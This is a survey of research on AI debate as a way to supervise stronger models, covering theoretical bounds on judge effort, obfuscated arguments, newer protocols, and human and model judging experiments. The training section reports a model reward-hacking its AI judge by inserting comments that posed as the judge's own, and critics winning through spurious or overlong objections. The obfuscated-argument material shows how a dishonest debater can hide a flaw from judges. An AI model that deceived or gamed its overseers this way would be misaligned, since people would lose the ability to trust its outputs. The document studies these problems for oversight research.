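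In their system, the debaters write every statement in an error-correcting code, so that two different statements differ in many places. At the end, the proposer adds a proof that a judge who had read and decoded everything would have ruled in its favour, or that the challenger had broken the coding rules. This proof uses the same encoding methods as the PCP theorem. The judge uses on the order of log N coin tosses to pick a few positions and checks whether the bits there are consistent.

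If the right answer is yes and the proposer plays well, the judge always says yes. If the right answer is no and the challenger plays well, the judge is wrong at most half the time, and checking the same debate 20 times with new coin tosses reduces the chance of error to about one in a million. Reading more of the debate would not extend the range of questions the judge can settle, because Condon's team also proved that a judge with this many coin tosses can't settle anything outside PSPACE, even by reading the whole debate.

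The two results are compatible because Condon and colleagues (1995) give the judge the whole input and count only the bits it reads from the debate. The lower bound of log₂ N comes entirely from input bits that the judge might need to look at, so it doesn't apply when reading the input isn't counted.

The coin tosses are also uncounted, but they don't explain the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied judges who can toss coins freely and may be wrong up to a third of the time. If the answer depends on every bit of an N-bit input, such a judge still has to read at least log₂ N − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input.

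The proof again uses pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, it uses a debate in which the proposer argues as it honestly would on the "yes" input and the challenger argues as it honestly would on the "no" input. The transcript could occur with either input, so the judge can only tell them apart by reading the bit where they differ. For any given result of the coin tosses, a judge that makes fewer than log₂ N − 3 reads has fewer than N/8 possible places to look. It therefore gives both inputs the same verdict for more than seven-eighths of the pairs, and is wrong about one input in each. The judge is then wrong in at least 7/16 of all cases, which is more than a third.

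Coin tosses can replace the challenger's pointer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives a version of the 1995 system for questions that have an ordinary debate definable by circuits of size s. The judge reads a constant number of bits and tosses about log₂ s coins. In cross-examination, the judge reads about log₂ s bits that the challenger has written, plus three more. Both methods must pick one place among roughly s possibilities, which takes about log₂ s bits, but only the newer measure includes those bits in what the judge reads.

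If reading the input is not counted, the count can leave out most of a human judge's work. A 40-page contract of 20,000 words takes up about a million bits, and reading it takes 80 minutes at 250 words per minute. The 1995 count would include none of that reading. It also assumes a judge who can interpret scattered bits from an algebraic code, which a person could do only with software. Like the PCP theorem, it offers no obvious way to include steps that depend on human judgement.

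### From bits to minutes

Debate query complexity does count the input bits that the judge reads, but it can still overstate the growth in human effort because most of the bits it counts are addresses. When a circuit grows from a million gates to a trillion, the bound rises from 23 to 43 bits, and all 20 extra bits are part of the disputed gate's number. The debate software would use this number to find and display the gate, so a person would not need to read it, and checking the gate would take as long as before. Similarly, the path method takes 1,001 bits for a circuit with a depth of 1,000, but 1,000 of those bits are pointers, so a person with suitable software would have to look at only one input bit. The path method's total is more than 40 times the 23 bits above, but the difference in human time is perhaps a few seconds.

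The measure can also understate the effort, because it counts every step as if it were as simple as an AND or an OR. When the disputed step is a human judgement, such as whether a clause is fair, it can't be broken down into gates, and the judge has to read the clause. A 300-word clause has about 14,400 bits, so going from a million to a trillion steps adds 20 bits to a total of more than 14,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total changes when a debate includes questions about human values.

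Doubly-efficient debate and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* avoid this problem by counting questions to a human oracle, but that count doesn't include how long each question is. Counting bits accounts for length, but two 30-word questions get the same count even if one takes a minute to answer and the other takes an afternoon.

Both units also leave out what the judge has to know beforehand. In cross-examination, the judge knows the circuit, including the type of every gate and which values feed into it. If the circuit has a regular pattern, a short program can supply this description. An argument in ordinary language has no such description. A judge ruling on step 734,112 must be sure that the debaters have listed the right premises for it and that the conclusion depends on it. If the judge can learn this only by studying the structure of the whole argument, the reading time could again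 grow with the argument's length, even though the bit count stays below 50.

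## When the flawed step is hard to find

The judge in a debate can skip nearly all of the transcript because the challenger points to the error. The challenger can do this only if it knows where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the honest side knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

### Debates about physics problems

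Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who could not solve them. They accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater supported an answer with sub-claims, the opponent objected to one of them, and the next round was about that sub-claim. The rules already blocked several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it meant.

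One tactic still worked for the dishonest debater, who built a long argument with very few flaws and did not know where they were either. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Simple logic is enough to build such an argument. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can then support each of these claims with two more, using a new even-odds statement each time, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater can only say that each claim has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

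An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one whose flaw is hard to find. The honest argument may consist of 1,024 claims that all have to be true, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them is wrong without saying which. Whichever side is lying, a claim picked at random will almost certainly be true. In the physics debates, one honest argument had reached about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To rule for the honest side on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

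Someone can be sure that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. RSA-2048, for example, is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. A challenger who could identify it, and keep identifying the false claim as the ranges got smaller, would have factored the number.

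Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that a search for factors is much harder to check than the quick test. They found no such clue in the physics arguments, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the tactic would win.

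### The premise that fails

Debate needs little human feedback only if an honest challenger can find the error. In the 2018 theorem, the challenger has unlimited computing power and can search the whole argument. In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer writes out every step, so the challenger can check each one. Neither condition holds if the full argument is too long to write out and the debaters expand only the parts in dispute.

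*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how much work debate stops saving when the flawed step is hard to find. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. If the challenger can name one faulty AI step, the proposer has to explain only that one, and the debaters write about 2,000 steps in all. If neither debater can tell which AI step is wrong, the challenger needs to see all 1,000 explanations.

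The challenger could pick sub-claims at random instead. If each claim splits into q sub-claims, the splitting goes on for d levels, and only one final claim is false, a random path reaches it with probability 1/q^d. Each debate still takes one human judgement, but finding the false claim takes on the order of q^d debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, because the argument is either short or wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of this kind.

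*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another remedy, in which the challenger tests whether the proposer can answer the kind of question it claims to have answered. In the RSA example, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and shows the product to a fresh copy of the proposer. If the copy claims that none of the ranges contains a factor, the challenger can prove it wrong. The test requires questions that look just like those in the debate but whose answers the challenger secretly knows. Even a single solved example is hard to make for some problems, such as finding an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to one fixed output.

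### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the challenger has to do. One debater, the prover, defends an answer and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
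2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The debate software draws one combination at random and works out the answer it implies. The prover gains points if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
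5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with 1,000 sub-claims, all of which have to be true, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator gives the main claim no chance of being true. It treats exactly one sub-claim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim. If it says that 99.9% is too low and a person judges the sub-claim, it gains 0.001 points 99.9% of the time and loses 0.999 points 0.1% of the time, for an average gain of zero.

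A dishonest estimator can use the same answers against an honest prover. If all 1,000 sub-claims are true, the estimator can still answer that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.001 off on each sub-claim, so the prover gains almost nothing by exposing it.

The protocol therefore favours honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing the answer to each sub-claim with probability at most ε, even in a coordinated way, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the example, making one randomly chosen sub-claim false changes each answer with probability 0.001 but always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. To compensate for the shrinking errors, the protocol multiplies the points at stake by ρ at each level.

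Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and keeps its argument ρ-stable has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be made small by giving the estimator more computing power. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated, so lying doesn't pay on average. Instability harms only honest provers, who may be unable to win with a correct argument.

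The limit is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. The estimator also has to adapt to the prover's strategy, and its size in the proof includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about 11 billion. To guarantee that a fully trained prover answers 95% of questions correctly when ρ = 4 and there are five levels, the theorem about training requires that stability and the ability to answer sub-claims each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million.

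In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision that corrected an error in the main theorem. The definition of stability given here is the revised one.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes wrote that she didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem she and Christiano originally described was how to accept the honest ones.

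### A protocol that rejects fragile arguments

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for every question. Under it, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The protocol uses a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*, which turns out to be the same as the smallest ρ for which an argument is ρ-stable. Suppose the proposer has split a claim into q sub-claims and given an answer to each, and everyone has agreed on a rule that derives the conclusion from the answers. An *overturning set* is any group of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every overturning set has a total weight of at least 1. Then

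ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

(An equivalent definition gives weights to the overturning sets instead. It asks for the largest total weight such that the sets containing any one sub-claim add up to at most 1.)

The debaters agree on a limit for ρ before they start. Each run then goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers the main question.
2. The proposer splits the question into sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers don't lead to its earlier answer under the agreed rule, it loses.
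3. The challenger calculates the best weights. If their total is above the limit, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with probability tᵢ / (t₁ + … + t_q), and the debate returns to step 2 for that sub-claim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. The proposer wins if the person agrees with its answer and loses otherwise.

If the proposer's first answer is false, the probability of catching it in one run is at least ρ^(−d). At any level where the proposer defends a false answer, correcting all its wrong answers to the sub-claims would also correct the conclusion, so these wrong answers form an overturning set and have a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The proposer then has to defend another false answer at the next level. The challenger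 picks a wrong answer at all d levels with probability at least ρ^(−d), and the person then rejects the final answer.

An honest proposer wins every run if it can keep every split within the limit and answer every sub-claim correctly. A single loss therefore exposes a false answer, and about 3ρ^d runs give a 95% chance of catching one. The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims; it doesn't have to identify the false ones.

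### Two thirds of the papers, or all of them

Suppose the proposer claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. A majority is 50, so the proposer must have wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66 for the majority claim to be false. The best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers and zero for the rest, which gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If the proposer is lying about the majority, the chance that a paper picked at random from the 66 was wrongly counted is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

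If all 99 papers must support the conclusion, one bad paper is enough to overturn it. Each paper then needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 99. The table also gives other cases, and ρ⁵ for a debate with five levels of such splits.

| Rule | Papers claimed in favour | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| All must support | 99 | 99 | 9.5 billion |
| Majority | 50 | 50 | 313 million |
| Majority | 55 | 9.2 | 65,000 |
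| Majority | 66 | 3.9 | 880 |
| Majority | 99 | 2.0 | 30 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* rounds the two-thirds case to ρ = 4, which gives 1,024. A 95% chance of catching a lie then takes about 3,070 runs with one human judgement each, or about 153 hours at three minutes per judgement. If every paper has to support the claim, the same chance takes 28.5 billion runs, three times as many judgements as asking about every final claim once. Both cases have 99⁵ final claims, so the difference comes entirely from how easily the conclusion can change.

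The size of the majority matters too. A claim that 50 of the 99 papers are in favour is nearly as fragile as a claim that all 99 are, because one error among the 50 would overturn it.

These totals assume that human judgements are never wrong. If 20% were wrong, an honest proposer would lose about 600 of the 3,070 runs, so people would have to judge each loss again before treating it as proof that the proposer lied.

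### Whose questions the lower bound counts

Li's team also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ when all answers are correct, and the final claims all ask different questions. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever verdict is right, has to ask the human oracle at least

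(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. For 95% reliability with five levels, that is about 920 questions if ρ is 4 and 8.6 billion if ρ is 99. The checker may see the whole tree of claims from the start, choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and talk to the proposer as much as it likes.

The proof relies on a set of claims that the checker rarely asks about. At the top split, some overturning set of sub-claims receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions, counting all questions about the claims below them. The same is true within each of those sub-claims. After d levels, this leaves an overturning set of final claims that receives at most 1/ρ^d of the questions. If people's answers were reversed on exactly that set, the right verdict would change, but the checker could notice only if one of its m questions fell inside the set, which has probability at most m/ρ^d.

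The "checker" in this theorem is the honest challenger and the judge combined, so the bound applies to the total number of questions they ask the oracle. It doesn't apply to human judgements alone, because the answers to the challenger's questions are predictions of what people would say. In the protocol above, the challenger asks no questions and the judge asks one per run, so people answer all of them, but another protocol could divide the questions differently between the two.

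The paper describes an extreme case of this, in which the proposer in doubly-efficient debate writes out all q^d final claims, the challenger points to a false one, and a person answers a single question. The debaters' work then grows exponentially with the number of levels, which the paper calls infeasible in most cases. With q = 99 and five levels, the debaters have to predict 9.5 billion human answers. At one second per prediction, 10,000 copies of a model could do this in 11 days, but ten levels would take them about 290 million years.

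As a compromise for stable arguments, the challenger could carry out the 3,070 runs against the proposer using its own predictions of the final judgements, and ask a person only when it predicts a catch. This is consistent with the bound because the challenger's predictions count as questions. The method works only if the predictions are very accurate. If one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, the challenger will raise about three false alarms in 3,070 runs, roughly as many as the genuine catches it can expect against a dishonest proposer.

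Training has a similar problem. A challenger that picks sub-claims at random from an argument with one flaw wins only one debate in q^d, so it may never get a win to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with stable arguments, it takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal.

### Arguments that are fragile by nature

Many sound arguments are as sensitive as the claim about all 99 papers. A mathematical proof fails if one step is invalid, so a proof that depends on q lemmas has a ρ of q. A protocol with a low limit on ρ would reject the proof even if every lemma is true.

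*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replies that people should be suspicious of an argument that needs every piece of evidence to be right if each piece rests on fuzzy human judgement. Small error rates add up over many necessary steps, as in the earlier 100-step example, so an honest argument of this kind would often fail even if people checked every step.

The reply works less well for proofs, whose steps are not fuzzy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and using debate for the rest. That leaves claims that depend on every part and also need human judgement, such as "no clause in this contract is unfair" or "nothing in this code would harm users". Safety reviews often have to establish claims of this form, and neither Lean nor a low limit on ρ helps with them.

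A proposer can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a stable one. For example, it could supply many tests of a program instead of arguing that every line is right. The conclusion then survives even if a few tests turn out to be poor evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a proposer can do this when each claim has enough independent evidence. The protocol doesn't check this independence, although safety depends on it here. If all the tests overlook the same kind of bug, a false claim can look well supported.

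### Using structure in the answers

The ρ^d bound assumes that a human's answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another, and that all the final questions differ. If all 99 sub-claims depend on the same question, one answer settles them all, so an argument that reuses a few key facts can need far less human feedback than the bound implies.

The bound still applies under robustness, the condition that Chen and colleagues use to replace debate with a single prover. If a conclusion survives errors in any share ε of its answers, ρ is at most about 1/ε, because weighting all the answers equally is enough to achieve that value. Unequal weights can make ρ smaller. In the five-level example with 66 of 99 in favour at every split, a false conclusion requires errors in at least 17⁵ of the 99⁵ final answers, or about one in 6,700. A single prover's work would therefore need about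 20,000 random checks for a 95% chance of catching a lie. The debate needs about 2,600 with the exact value of ρ, because the challenger looks only at sub-claims that the proposer says are in favour.

The single prover also has to do far more work than the debaters. It must answer all 9.5 billion final questions before the judge picks a sample, while they expand only 495 sub-claims per run. It commits to its answers with a short cryptographic fingerprint, which protects only against provers with realistic computing power. A version that withstands unlimited computing power requires more questions to the oracle, roughly in proportion to the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers.

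Another procedure by Chen and colleagues gets past the bound, even when one wrong answer changes the conclusion. It needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle's answers must be values of a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. For example, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most 1,000, agree on at most one in a million of a billion possible inputs. The prover encodes all its questions and answers as polynomials and commits to them. A single false answer makes the prover's polynomial differ from the true one at almost every point, so one check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

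Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, and Chen and colleagues mention the web as an example. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to process the whole database to provide it. With human judgement, the random point would usually not correspond to a question a person could understand.

Chen and colleagues see their result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that methods of this kind will extend to human judgement, because they would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgement. Anyone with access to a reward model can read its code, but a proof based on that code would establish only what the model predicts. People would still have to check whether its predictions match their own judgements.

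## What experiments with debate show about the judge's effort

The theorems give the number of questions or bits that an ideal judge needs. In experiments, human and AI judges have read debates and picked a winner, so one can compare how much they read with how often they were right.

### Six pixels of an image

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that saw only four or six pixels of an image. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of images of 28 by 28 pixels. It was a small neural network that the team had trained to guess the digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each before the judge decided.

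| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge was more accurate with four pixels from a debate than with six random ones, as long as the liar had to name its digit in advance. Giving the judge only two digits to choose between doesn't inflate the figures in the last column, because the honest debater had to be able to beat a liar claiming any of the nine false digits.

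The judge saw less than 1% of each image, but a six-pixel game required about 60,000 trial verdicts from it. The debaters chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge would rule on each. These verdicts take little compute when the judge is a small network. With a human judge, the debaters would have to practise on a model of that person, and training such a model also takes human judgements.

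Irving's team also built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The team found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

### Judging stories without reading them

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested whether debate helps human judges answer questions about a story they haven't read. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Two debaters with access to the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop. For comparison, other sessions used *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for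 the wrong answer half the time.

Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. GPT-4 replaced the debaters in some sessions. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The table's estimate of text per session is the average number of rounds multiplied by the average text per round.

| Debaters | Format | Sessions | Rounds | Characters of argument | Share of story quoted | Judge accuracy |
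|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 3,600 | 3.5% | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 5.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 4,500 | 1.7% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 3,900 | 2.6% | 80% |

With human debaters, judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debates had 68% as many rounds as the consultancies, which is the figure Michael and colleagues give for their length. But debaters wrote more per round, so the judge had only about 11% less text to read. With GPT-4 as the debater, judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between debate and consultancy.

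The judges' scores combine accuracy and effort. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who answered 50:50 at the start and stopped would score −1. Human debates did better, averaging −0.89, but the other three formats did worse, averaging between −1.16 and −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 points of the loss. In the human consultancies, the rest came from judges who were confident and wrong. Judges in these consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, but their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50:50 every time.

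Some judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest side.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Readers with unlimited access to the stories had scored 89% on a similar but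 less strictly filtered set of questions, so debate gave judges most of the improvement in accuracy that reading the stories would have given them.

Debate probably also saved the judges time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements and report more than a thousand hours of annotator time. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took at least nine minutes on average. Reading one of the stories takes about 20 minutes at 250 words per minute, so a debate cuts the judge's time roughly in half. But a person who has read a story can answer all the questions about it, and with three or four questions per story the saving disappears. In the 2023 study, debate took more human time overall, because two human debaters had to work with the story instead of one judge.

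Comparing debate with consultancy also favours debate, because the judge in a consultancy hears only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in one study of trained debaters, the strongest alternative to debate was *double consultancy*, where the judge sees a separate argument for each answer. Part of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, whether or not they answer each other.

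All of these debaters were much weaker than today's models. Khan's results give some reason to expect that stronger debaters would help the judge. A model judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Its accuracy fell when consultants became more persuasive.

### What extra effort buys

Khan's team varied the effort judges put into a debate in several ways, and most of these changes made little difference to the quality of the verdicts.

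Some judges read a finished transcript, while others could question the debaters after every round. Both groups were equally accurate, so asking questions took time without improving accuracy. The researchers had expected questions to help, since a judge can use them to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Longer arguments didn't clearly help either. One trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350 words. Across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the reading could have changed accuracy by at most six points. Extra rounds didn't help model judges. On 400 questions, they did best after one or two rounds, and the weakest judge became noticeably less accurate as the debate went on.

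When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's judgements on the same question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. At nine minutes each, six judgements take 54 minutes, long enough for one person to read the story twice.

Asking more people only when the first judge is unsure would take less time. Judges who were at least 75% sure made up 65% of the total and were right 94% of the time. If only the other 35% of questions went to five more people, each question would need an average of 2.75 judgements, or about 25 minutes, which is still slightly longer than reading the story.

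### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In the story experiments, the debaters know something the judge cannot know, so even a one-sided argument supplies missing facts. Results are much less consistent when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard test sets before a GPT-4 judge. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse than when it answered by itself. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2. A larger 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, compared debate, consultancy and direct answers, with weak models judging strong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Kenton's study covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than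 in the story experiments. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

A possible reason is that a judge who can work out the answer alone has little use for a debate, while a judge who can't may also be unable to tell which side is right. The judge then has to read the transcript without getting information they can use.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions where debate does help. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic accepted or rejected it, and both then argued for their positions. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

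The experiments used five pairs of models. In three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and these judges rejected hardly any more correct ones.

Unlike the unsuccessful pairs, the successful ones had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A critic can therefore reduce a judge's effort in the wrong way, by replacing checks the judge would otherwise have made.

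Judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairs. A human judge working this way would read one solution and one critique instead of a four-part exchange. Elasky and colleagues used only models as judges, but they cite work by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems, which someone has to spend time ruling out.

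### People with mistaken beliefs

Judges in the story experiments started without an opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who already had one, about half of whom began with a false belief. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three arguments per side of up to 100 words each, so a judge had at most 600 words to read. The study had 507 participants, about a hundred in each of five conditions.

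| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and it took each person only a few minutes of reading. But with about a hundred judges, the standard error is about five points, so 57.6% is only one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be chance, since its standard error is about seven points. Judges in the story experiments were right far more often, but they had quotations that the software had verified, and they didn't start with false beliefs.

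In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes with a coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Counting the judges' votes was more useful than having them discuss the debate, and it took no extra time from them.

Debate helped model judges less. When Carro's team gave the models no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Enlarging a panel of model judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve its verdicts. A developer who replaces human judges with cheap models to save time may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

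### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for its original purpose, to train a model. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve difficult mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In ordinary training, the model earned a reward for convincing the judge. In debate training, the same model also wrote critiques, and as critic it earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

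In ordinary training, the model soon learned to fool the judge. For example, it inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed. The share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, the share peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak of ordinary training.

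The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points because, on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

These results depended on limiting how much the judge had to read. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. A judge who reads everything, unlike the judge in the theorems, can be swayed by length.

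A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Extra rounds may therefore be most useful to judges who can't check the work themselves.

Kenton's team also tried pairwise comparison, in which the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. The model learned to fool this judge even sooner than the judge that saw a single solution. Its choices were often based on something other than correctness. In this case comparison made the verdicts more exploitable, although comparing two outputs is often easier than scoring one.

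Debate training doesn't always prevent such exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues where solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton's group rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side the truth favoured, the critic improved only slowly.

An AI model judged these debates, giving eight verdicts on every solution to reduce noise. Eight human verdicts would take 72 minutes per solution, at the nine minutes per judgement estimated for Khan's experiments.

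### Has anyone measured how the effort grows?

None of the experiments described here measures an order of growth. To do that, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the task and record how much judging it takes to reach the same accuracy. Irving's group changed the number of pixels the judge saw but not the size of the image. Khan's team changed the length of the arguments, but the stories were all about the same length. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, did measure a trend, but it varied how much stronger the supervised system was than its supervisor. As that gap widened, success rates fell for debate and every other method tested.

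Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their logarithmic bound describes debates with real judges. These experiments can't answer this question because the bound is for a judge who reads a few selected bits, whereas the judges of written debates read the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues point out this difference.

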